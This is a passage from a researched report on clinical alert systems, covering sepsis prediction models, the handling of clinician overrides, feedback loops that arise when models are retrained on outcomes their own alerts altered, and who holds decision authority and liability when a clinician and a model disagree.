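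At the outside hospital, COMPOSER produced 78% to 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler neural network. But the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed, rising from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care and from 13.0% to 13.4% in the emergency department. If both measures count the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen almost as steeply as false ones. The researchers held sensitivity at 80%, which should have prevented such a fall, so the two measures probably count alarms differently. Still, the small rise in the share of correct alarms is a reason not to rely on the large drop in false ones. COMPOSER also handles missing data differently from the simpler network, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction.

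Shashikumar and colleagues admit it is not obvious what a clinician should do with an indeterminate result, but they suggest ordering the missing tests in some cases. A hospital could also track how often the model abstains, since a rising rate would suggest that the hospital's patients or data have changed and the model needs retuning.

### Hiding the alerts that clinicians would dismiss

A hospital can also leave the original alerts unchanged and train a second model to predict which ones clinicians will override, then hide those. In a test on about 3.5 million medication alerts from one US health system, such a model could have hidden 54% of the alerts while showing 99% of those that clinicians acted on. By these figures, clinicians would have acted on about 19% of the alerts they saw, up from 9%. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician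 prescribing patterns*, describes this kind of suppression as feasible in single-site studies.

The 99% refers to alerts that clinicians followed, which are not necessarily the ones their patients needed. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, physicians overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney-related drug warnings (78%). Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and judged only 29% appropriate. A model that predicted physicians' responses perfectly would hide all 3,221 warnings. If the reviewed overrides were typical, physicians should have heeded about 2,270 of them. The sample came from only 35 prescribers, so the true number could be quite different. The usual accuracy measures would not reveal this problem. Training the model on reviewers' judgments instead of physicians' responses would be safer but would require reviewing many records.

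Researchers at Vanderbilt used predictions of which alerts clinicians would dismiss to improve the alerts rather than hide them. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes how Siru Liu trained a model on two years of responses to alerts, then examined which patient characteristics led it to predict a dismissal. She used these to generate suggestions for changing the alerts' rules. For example, if clinicians nearly always dismissed a screening reminder for hospice patients, staff could add an exception for those patients. People can check a written exception before it takes effect, which is much harder with a model that hides alerts one by one.

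### Working out what an override means

Clinicians may override good advice because they are busy or unsure how to carry it out. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose separating such overrides from real disagreements before a model learns from them. Their proposal is for software that recommends treatments for chronic diseases, where a clinician can accept, modify or reject each recommendation. They divide overrides into five kinds.

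| Kind of override | Reason | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that the system does not | The patient admits to not taking a medication | The patient information the model uses |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information but disagrees | An experienced internist rejects a heart-failure drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The model's estimate of how good the recommendation is |
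| Workflow | The clinician agrees but cannot act now | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing; the override stays out of the training data |
| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist | The estimate of the clinician's capability, and perhaps the support they receive |

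Clinicians do not label their overrides by kind, so the software would have to infer the kind from any reason the clinician gave, the action they took instead, their past overrides, and how colleagues responded to the same advice. Because these clues are often ambiguous, it would assign a probability to each kind.

The framework then treats each response as a preference between two actions, much as developers train language models on people's choices between two answers. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a* to the recommendation *r* is

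P(*a* preferred to *r*) = σ(β × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

*R* is the estimated value of an action, given the patient's condition and how the clinic is paid. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Capability, κ, runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between areas of medicine for the same clinician. If the alternative is worth one unit less than the recommendation, a clinician with a β of 2 would choose the alternative 12% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 would do so 38% of the time. An override by the more capable clinician is therefore stronger evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

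A modified recommendation is even more informative. If a clinician keeps the recommended drug but halves the dose, the edit shows that the recommendation was nearly right and that the dose should be lower.

Without the adjustment for capability, the system can learn to withhold good advice that is difficult to follow. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. In their example, the system advises 50 primary care clinicians to start SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that cut hospitalizations for heart failure by about 26%. The 15 clinicians who have experience with the treatment accept the advice, and the 35 who have little refer their patients to a cardiologist instead. A system that counts every response equally would rate referral as better and stop recommending the drugs. The framework would give more weight to the 15 experienced clinicians, keep recommending the drugs, and offer the others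 a dosing schedule and a check of the relevant blood results.

In the training formula, β both sets the probability and weights each response, so a response counts roughly in proportion to β squared. The 15 experienced clinicians therefore outweigh the others only if their β is more than about 1.5 times as large. That ratio depends on how steeply β rises with capability, which someone has to choose.

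The estimates of capability are also partly circular. The system estimates the value of each action from clinicians' choices, giving capable clinicians more weight, then estimates each clinician's capability from how well those values predict their choices, and repeats the two steps. A clinician who rightly rejects bad advice could therefore look incapable and lose influence, and one who accepts nearly everything could look like an expert. Singh and colleagues recognize the circularity and would discard any version whose preferred actions were associated with worse outcomes in patients set aside for testing. That check is also difficult, because patients whose clinicians override a recommendation may be sicker to begin with.

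The framework does not protect against mistakes that experts share, and may amplify them. Singh and colleagues also say that it is better suited to long-term care, where clinicians repeatedly make similar decisions and can see the results, than to one-off drug warnings or sepsis scores. For a sepsis alert, a hospital can try to find out whether the patient developed sepsis, so it has less need to infer anything from clinicians' preferences.

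Singh and colleagues work at a company called Altitude and developed the framework while running such a system in clinics whose pay depends on patients' outcomes. They report no validation, though they say it is under way. As a simpler precaution for any system that learns from clinicians' responses, they also suggest weighting the responses by each clinician's experience or past performance and monitoring whether the recommendations drift toward easier treatments.

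## When does learning from overrides make a model worse?

Retraining a model on overrides can make it worse, because clinicians' responses are an unreliable record of which patients were ill. A clinician may dismiss an alert out of haste. Clinicians also respond only to alerts that appear, so nobody corrects the model about the patients it missed. An alert can also change a patient's care, which can change the outcome that maintainers later use for retraining. Most evidence on the extent of the damage comes from simulations, and estimates range from barely noticeable to severe.

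### Treating a dismissal as "no sepsis"

A model learns from labels, the recorded answers that its predictions should match. Clinicians' replies to TREWS alerts could serve as labels. Henry and colleagues do not describe retraining the model on these replies, but their counts show what would happen if someone did. Some of the figures below were calculated by subtraction.

| Clinician's response | Sepsis by the researchers' later definition | No sepsis by that definition |
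|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Evaluated the alert but did not confirm it | 2,215 | 15,384 |
| Never evaluated the alert | 430 | 2,918 |
| Saw no alert | 1,772 | 436,056 |

Clinicians dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who met the definition of sepsis, so labeling every dismissal "no sepsis" would mislabel those alerts. Labeling every confirmation "sepsis" would mislabel even more alerts, because 49% of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not meet the definition. Clinicians found 40% more cases of sepsis among these patients than the definition did (10,644 against 7,603). Recalibrating the model on their answers would therefore raise its predicted risks on average, although a hospital that set out to learn from dismissals would probably expect them to fall.

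Clinicians' judgments matched the researchers' definition of sepsis on 74% of the evaluated alerts, with a kappa of only 0.40. Neither is a fully reliable measure of who had sepsis. Clinicians judged the patient's condition when they evaluated the alert, often before all the test results were in, while the definition required organ dysfunction within 48 hours of signs and orders suggesting an infection. If a clinician recognized an infection early and antibiotics prevented organ damage, the clinician was right to act, but the patient does not count as a case. If a clinician ordered antibiotics for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, the patient may count as a case without having had sepsis. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how to identify sepsis from records, and that some of their cases may have been other conditions that resemble it.

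The wrongful dismissals followed a pattern. After adjustment for other factors, emergency department clinicians were less than half as likely as others to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis (risk ratio 0.47), and clinicians who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the past 30 days were about a third less likely to do so. Random mistakes would do limited harm. If clinicians wrongly dismissed 29% of correct alerts regardless of the patient, a model trained on their answers would underestimate every risk by the same proportion and still rank patients in the right order.

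Suppose emergency clinicians wrongly dismiss 20% of correct alerts and ward clinicians wrongly dismiss 43%, which is roughly that ratio. An emergency patient and a ward patient both have a 30% risk of sepsis. If clinicians never wrongly confirm an alert, a model trained on their dismissals would estimate the emergency patient's risk at 24% and the ward patient's at 17%. With an alert threshold of 20%, the ward patient would no longer trigger an alert.

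The same could happen to patients who fall ill in the evening or at night, when clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often. Henry and colleagues suggest that on a busy late shift, dismissing an alert may seem quicker than evaluating it and completing the documentation. A model that uses the time of day could learn from these dismissals that sepsis is rarer at night. It could also learn to ignore patients without the typical signs of sepsis, who might benefit most from an early warning.

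### Patients who never trigger an alert

Feedback on TREWS was one-sided because clinicians had no alert to confirm or dismiss for the 1,772 encounters with sepsis that it missed. A hospital can use clinicians' responses to estimate what share of its alerts are right, but not what share of sick patients the model detects. If it assumed that every patient without a confirmed alert was healthy, it would mislabel 4,417 (45%) of the encounters with sepsis, and TREWS would appear to have missed none.

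One-sided feedback also makes some mistakes permanent. In the previous section's example, a hospital stopped flagging patients who had just had surgery, because only ten of 200 such alerts were right. Suppose an infection later spreads through the surgical wards, and 60 of 200 such alerts would now be right. Because the alerts no longer appear, clinicians can't confirm them, and the model never gets the feedback that would bring them back.

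Using outcomes from patients' records avoids part of this problem, because every patient has a record. But a diagnosis depends on someone looking for the illness. An alert may prompt a clinician to order the lactate test that reveals sepsis, while a similar patient who triggers no alert may never have it. The records will then understate how many cases the model misses.

### How false alarms can come to look correct

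Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model whose mistakes altered its own training data. They used the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of patients died. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the clinicians believe it. They give comfort care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

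The simulation has four steps:

1. The researchers train a model on older records and set its threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of survivors.
2. The model makes predictions for a new batch of patients. Whenever it flags someone who really survived, the program may change the recorded outcome to death. The probability of a change equals the clinicians' trust, so at 50% trust about half of the false alarms become deaths.
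3. The researchers retrain the model on the altered records.
4. They reset the threshold so that the model again flags 20% of recorded survivors, and test it on separate records that nobody has altered. Then they return to step 2 with another batch.

When clinicians trusted the model completely, its false-positive rate (the share of true survivors it flagged) rose with each update, while the area under the curve (AUC) stayed about the same.

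A simplified version shows why. Assume that the model always ranks patients in the same order, and that the maintainers set its threshold using only the newest batch of 1,000 patients. Without the model's influence, 900 of them would survive, and the model flags 180 of those. With complete trust, all 180 enter the records as deaths. That leaves 720 recorded survivors, none of them flagged. To flag 20% of these, the maintainers lower the threshold until it catches another 144. In the next batch, the model will flag 324 of the 900 patients who would otherwise survive, or 36%. In general:

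next false-positive rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × trust × current false-positive rate

| Clinicians' trust | At launch | After one update | After two updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 34% | 45% | 71% |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 100% |

The AUC never changes here because it depends only on how the model ranks the patients. A hospital that calculated the false-positive rate from its own records would also be misled, because the rate would match its 20% target after every update.

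In the full simulation, the maintainers also use the original, unaltered records to set the threshold, which slows the rise. Adam and colleagues found, as the table suggests, that skeptical clinicians greatly reduced the damage. The researchers also simulated clinicians whose trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not another, because they measured the rate on the original training records, where the second model seemed to be improving. Clinicians who judge a model by its performance on old test data could likewise keep trusting one that is getting worse.

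The rise in false positives also depended on how the model was updated. Refitting it on all the records, old and new, limited the rise. Refitting it on the past year alone was among the worst choices, because a method that adapts quickly to real changes also picks up false labels quickly. Earlier research on the same hospital's data had found this the best way to adapt to a new record system.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and few hospitals would withdraw treatment because of a score. But a false sepsis alert can lead a clinician to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can help a patient without sepsis meet a definition of it like the one used for TREWS.

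### How correct alerts can come to look false

Successful treatment distorts the records in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of serious illness, and an alert appears for anyone above 30%. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent half of the expected cases, so 20 patients fall ill. A model retrained on these outcomes estimates the risk for such patients at 20% and stops flagging them, and if the next 100 go untreated as a result, 40 of them fall ill.

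Another retraining would bring the alert back, and the model could keep alternating. It could also settle on a wrong answer. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If clinicians treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30%. The patient then gets enough treatment to lower the risk to 30%, but less than an untreated risk of 50% would justify.

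Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of distortion with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston, using models that predicted death and acute kidney injury. A model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Even a 9% loss would raise false alarms in the first section's sepsis example from 490 to about 1,330.

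When a model gives many sick patients low risk scores, false alarms increase. The hospital has to lower the alert threshold to find as many sick patients as before, and the lower threshold also flags more healthy patients.

Using one model can also make another less accurate. In a second scenario, clinicians were already using a kidney-injury model when developers built a model to predict death, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the data for any later model. When clinicians used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that retrains its sepsis model may therefore have to consider every other alert that affects the same patients.

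### A deterioration alert in Toronto

The best check on these simulations comes from CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with.

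The researchers then simulated retraining, assuming that an alert had a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of saving a patient who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. The 10% figure best matched what they had seen on the wards. They estimated that contaminated outcomes would change CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the changes would add up. The losses could become serious at a hospital that retrained every two months.

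The small effect is only partly reassuring, because the more outcomes an alert prevents, the more it contaminates its own training data. Vaid's and Adam's results also suggest that the AUC alone is a poor test, because false alarms can multiply while the AUC hardly changes.

Colacci and colleagues found that removing doubtful outcomes before retraining may help. They removed every patient who had triggered an alert but had no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. But this also discards many accurate labels. In the first section's example, 160 of 650 alerts were right. If clinicians' responses prevented 10% of those 160 cases, 506 flagged patients would have no recorded sepsis, 16 because the alert helped them and 490 because it was a false alarm. Removing all 506 would remove 16 misleading labels and 490 accurate ones. Every flagged patient left in the new data would have sepsis,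 so the retrained model may greatly overestimate the risk of similar patients, and the AUC might not reveal this.

Adam and colleagues tested removing all flagged patients from the new data, whatever their outcome. In their simulation, this did almost as well as removing only the labels known to be wrong. Deleting the least confident positive predictions did worse than deleting positive cases at random. But in the sepsis example, removing all flagged patients would discard 160 of the 200 patients with sepsis, so the model would learn almost nothing new about the patients it is most important to recognize.

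### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

A hospital could leave the model unchanged and hide its less reliable predictions. The previous section described a model that learned from overrides which alerts to hide. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, instead trained an "auditor" on patients' outcomes to recognize predictions likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. Because this kind of auditor doesn't learn from clinicians' responses, hasty overrides can't mislead it.

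The researchers tested three auditors on emergency department records from Vanderbilt and a Boston hospital. In the triage task, the model predicted whether an arriving patient would die or need intensive care within a day. In the discharge task, it predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. The researchers took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how the clinicians would respond to the predictions. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. In those cases, they always accepted the prediction for patients who were elderly, took at least five medications, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else.

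The table gives the AUC, with a range for the three auditors.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
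| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding the model's predictions helped when clinicians were more accurate than the model and did harm when they were less accurate. In the Boston discharge task, clinicians did best with no model. A hospital would therefore need to know whether its clinicians or the model are more accurate before installing an auditor. If the clinicians are clearly better, switching the model off might work just as well.

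The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of hiding predictions, because its clinicians are very obedient. Real clinicians reject most alerts, including many for older patients with several illnesses. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate and got similar results, but they did not test the simulation without the automatic acceptance rule.

They also examined fairness, measured as the average gap between groups in sensitivity and in false-positive rate. They compared white patients with others, men with others, and patients under 50 with older ones. An auditor might learn that the model performs poorly for one group and hide most of that group's predictions, so that only other patients benefit. This did not happen in the experiments. With a realistic model, the gaps were often smaller when the auditor hid some predictions than when clinicians saw them all. But when clinicians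 were more accurate than the model, their unaided decisions were at least as fair as their decisions with an auditor.

A small gap in error rates between groups doesn't guarantee that the auditor shows predictions equally often for each group, so a hospital should also count hidden predictions by group. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to assume that any prediction the auditor shows them is correct. If the patient population then changes and nobody updates the auditor, it will let through more mistakes, and clinicians will be less alert to them.

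### What the remedies cost

Independent review can correct hasty dismissals. For *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, trained reviewers read the records of 3,995 hospital stays in which the patient's risk score rose, about 1,000 from each health system. They found a true deterioration in 2,480 (62%). The rest were false alarms, such as a fast pulse in a patient who had just got out of bed. The reviewers could use notes written after the score rose, so they knew more than a clinician answering an alert. But those notes contained the treating clinicians' opinions, which may have influenced the reviewers.

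Finding patients with sepsis whom the model missed takes much more work than finding those whose alerts were wrongly dismissed. About one in eight TREWS dismissals was for a patient with sepsis, so reviewers would need to read roughly 160 to find 20 cases. Only one in 247 patients without an alert had sepsis, so finding 20 would take about 4,900 records. At ten minutes per record, the first review would take 27 hours and the second more than 800. A hospital could save time by reviewing a larger share of the patients who scored just below the threshold, received antibiotics or moved to intensive care, but it would then have to weight the results so that these patients did not count too heavily.

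Reviewers can't tell what would have happened to a patient without the alert. To estimate that, the hospital needs outcomes from patients whose care the alert did not affect. It could switch the alert off for a while, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) notes that this may leave a dedicated response team with nothing to do. With a randomized control group, the team can continue to treat everyone else.

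Testing a model only on the control group gives an unbiased result but uses fewer patients. Averaging in results from the treated group can make a hospital choose the wrong model. A model that is good at finding patients who benefit from treatment will look bad among treated patients, because treatment prevents the outcomes it predicted. Chen and colleagues use the control group to estimate how likely each treated patient was to fall ill without treatment, then use those estimates to reweight the treated patients. In their tests, this identified the better model more reliably than using the control group alone.

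For retraining, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a permanent "holdout set", a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Untreated patients who had a score can't substitute for this group, because clinicians had a reason not to treat them. A small holdout set makes the update inaccurate, and a large one leaves more patients without the benefit of the score. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the total cost at the best holdout size grows with the two-thirds power of the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would mean four times the total cost, or half as much per patient, which favors sharing one holdout set among hospitals with similar patients.

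If the alert works, some patients in a holdout set will be worse off without it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls for careful thought about the ethics for this reason. In the CONCERN trial described earlier, there were four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions with the nurses' warning score. If that benefit is real, withholding the score from 500 patients would lead to about two more deaths. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternative is inaccurate scores for everyone, which may do more harm in total. That argument is strong for the hospital's patients as a group, but the 500 would still bear the added risk. The argument is much easier to accept when nobody has shown that the alert helps, as with most sepsis models, because the holdout set then also tests whether it does.

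A holdout set removes the alert's influence on the outcomes but doesn't make the diagnoses accurate. Clinicians can still overlook sepsis in a patient without an alert, so some of these records would need independent review too.

Monitoring is easier, but it requires more than one measure. In the simplified version of Adam's simulation, the AUC and the recorded false-positive rate stayed constant while the number of alerts rose sharply. Hospitals can count alerts without knowing any patient's diagnosis. A rise may only mean that patients are sicker, but it gives staff a reason to review a sample. They can then use labels they trust to estimate the false-positive rate, the share of missed cases and the model's calibration. Vaid and his colleagues also want hospitals to record when a prediction influenced a patient's care. These records would show which outcomes may be contaminated, but not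 how the patients would have fared without the prediction.

A model can also get worse without retraining. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested different schedules on past records, where the model could not have influenced what happened. Without retraining, the AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and a measure of calibration error roughly quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only to 0.838 and calibration improved. Monthly retraining worked about as well. Because the AUC fell by only about 0.01 per year without retraining, a hospital that retrained every month on contaminated outcomes could lose more performance than it gained. It could check for this by testing each new version against the current one on held-out or independently reviewed patients, and release the new version only if it does better.

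## Who decides when clinician and model disagree, and who is answerable?

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard them and instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

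Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he could not order anything else. The patient got a different treatment because a physician happened to be within earshot. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case except to say that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. The article does not report whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was right but the protocol's treatment was wrong for her. The software only warned of sepsis, and the hospital's protocol and the charge nurse's rank turned that warning into an order.

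### Alerts that inform, ask for a reason or block

A clinician can override a passive alert by doing nothing. Overriding an interruptive alert takes a click, and sometimes a typed reason. Requiring a reason adds little pressure, since prescribers in the Veterans Affairs study described earlier could meet the requirement by pressing the space bar. A "hard stop" blocks the order until the prescriber takes a further step, usually a phone call to the pharmacy.

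A randomized trial that began in Philadelphia in August 2006 tested an alert that came close to a hard stop. The alert was about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes that bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, in which nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals either received the new alert or continued with the phone calls.

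The alert stopped the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could get past it by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immunity. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

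The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared. Clinicians who got the alert therefore reordered the drug in 43% of cases, about half the control group's 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar describe them as 88% less likely to reorder it, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

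The university's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the researchers could ethically withhold it from the control group. It approved the trial on condition that they checked for harm every month. After about six months the board stopped the trial because the alert had interfered with treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as prevention. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm.

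The trial included 2,000 clinicians, but the alerts involved only 52 patients, so the four whose treatment was disrupted by the block were about one in 13. The measure of success also hid the problem, because it counted giving up on a drug the patient needed as a correct response. Nobody reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled, so the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm.

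A block is easiest to justify when exceptions are rare, a delay is safe, and someone who can lift the block answers immediately. In Philadelphia, delay was unsafe for some patients because they urgently needed the drug. Removing a block may not be dangerous. The Brigham removed its block on "contraindicated" drug pairs, and there was no harm in the 43 cases checked, though that is too few to rule out a harm that affects one patient in 20.

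A hospital can also create something like a hard stop without software, through a policy that staff must follow every alert. At Hart's hospital, the software didn't block him, but he needed more determination to depart from the protocol than most prescribers need to phone a pharmacist.

### The case for leaving the decision with the clinician

Clinicians can observe things that are missing from the model's data. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, said that some patients look unwell while their laboratory results and monitors show nothing wrong. In Hart's case, the decisive fact was a catheter that anyone examining the patient could see.

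UC Davis Health tried the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device did. The hospital dropped the device after about a year and gave a milder explanation, that the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

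Clinicians, unlike software, are also answerable for the care they give. A nurse who gives a treatment they believe to be dangerous can't expect to shift the blame to the alert. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), in *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, assigns clinicians the job of deciding, using professional judgment, whether, when and how a model's output should affect care. It seems unfair to hold clinicians responsible for a result while denying them the power to change it.

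### The case against relying on clinicians to catch errors

*Clinician in the loop*, a critique in The BMJ (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), opens with a thyroid ultrasound in which the doctor judges a lump to be a harmless cyst but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it.

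Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" policies, which have a clinician review a model's output before anyone acts on it, shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They doubt that clinicians can care for patients while reliably detecting errors in complex systems whose workings they can't inspect.

Mitchell's hospital, part of Kaiser Permanente, requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false, and says that answering them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Alerts that are right half the time are right twice as often as the TREWS sepsis alert, so even a fairly good system can create this problem if staff aren't allowed to decide which alerts can wait. Kaiser Permanente says that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that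 it tests and monitors the tools continuously.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are bad at monitoring automated systems, especially very reliable ones. If a model makes one mistake in every 200 outputs and a clinician reviews 20 outputs each working day, the clinician will see about one mistake every two weeks. A quick glance will be enough for the other 199 outputs. Improving the model makes its remaining mistakes rarer and so harder to catch. AHRQ also warns that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practice, which would make them worse at noticing the model's mistakes. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest that training and explanations don't reliably prevent clinicians from missing such mistakes. Clinicians also reject some correct warnings. TREWS users rejected 29% of those they evaluated.

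Some hospital executives share these doubts. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are not enough humans anyway, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said at the same event that human review of every output is neither feasible nor necessary. He thought people were essential where someone must act on the result, such as a clinician giving fluids to a patient whom the AI has found to be deteriorating for lack of them. Hart was in almost exactly that position, and he was useful because he refused to give the fluids.

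### Separating authority from the job of catching errors

Critics argue against using clinicians as the main safeguard, but their argument does not imply that clinicians should lose the power to override. A hospital can leave the final decision with the people treating the patient while holding the model's developers and maintainers responsible for how often it is wrong. AMIA takes roughly this position. It states that a human check is not enough, and calls for hospitals to define who is accountable before they introduce a model and to keep monitoring its accuracy, failures and how people use it.

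Before a hospital adopts a model, Pfeffer and Adusumalli would work out whether it can respond to what the model finds. For instance, Stanford would calculate how many more cardiologists it needed before introducing a tool to analyze heart ultrasounds. This would prevent some alert fatigue, because staff would not receive warnings that they have no time or appointments to deal with. To address wrong warnings, which this planning would not prevent, Obermeyer wants a way to find faulty algorithms before hospitals use them. He points out that new drugs have to pass a gatekeeper, while hospitals often have to check AI tools themselves.

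Nurses have particular reason to want a say before a hospital introduces a system, since they do much of the work that alerts create and often can't change the orders that follow. Beebe's union contract let her request a formal discussion with management before the BioButton was introduced, but she says managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses had to respond or whether the device worked on different body types. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, admits he first staffed his team with doctors and no nurses. He now advises asking nurses first and, "if the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse". That is good advice about how work on a ward is done, but it would go too far as a rule for deciding treatment, because a nurse can also be wrong about whether a patient has sepsis.

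A hospital could give nurses' objections more weight without giving nurses the final say. When a nurse objects, the sepsis protocol could require staff to pause the fluids and a physician to come to the bedside within, say, ten minutes. The time limit matters because delay is dangerous if the patient does have sepsis. Under this rule, Hart would not have had to rely on luck to get the fluids paused and a physician to the bedside.

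### Liability for overriding an alert

In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused harm. Neither following an alert nor overriding it settles the question. But juries decide many of these cases, and they may see an overridden alert that turned out to be right as a warning the clinician ignored.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a cancer in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the jurors learned how often it was wrong. The table gives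 the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
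| The AI found it, and 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who missed an abnormality fared worse with jurors if the AI had found it than if no AI had been used. If the AI had missed it too, that did not significantly protect them. In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's positive results were wrong removed the whole penalty for missing what the AI had found. In the cancer case, the same information made a much smaller difference (5.6 points), which could easily be chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

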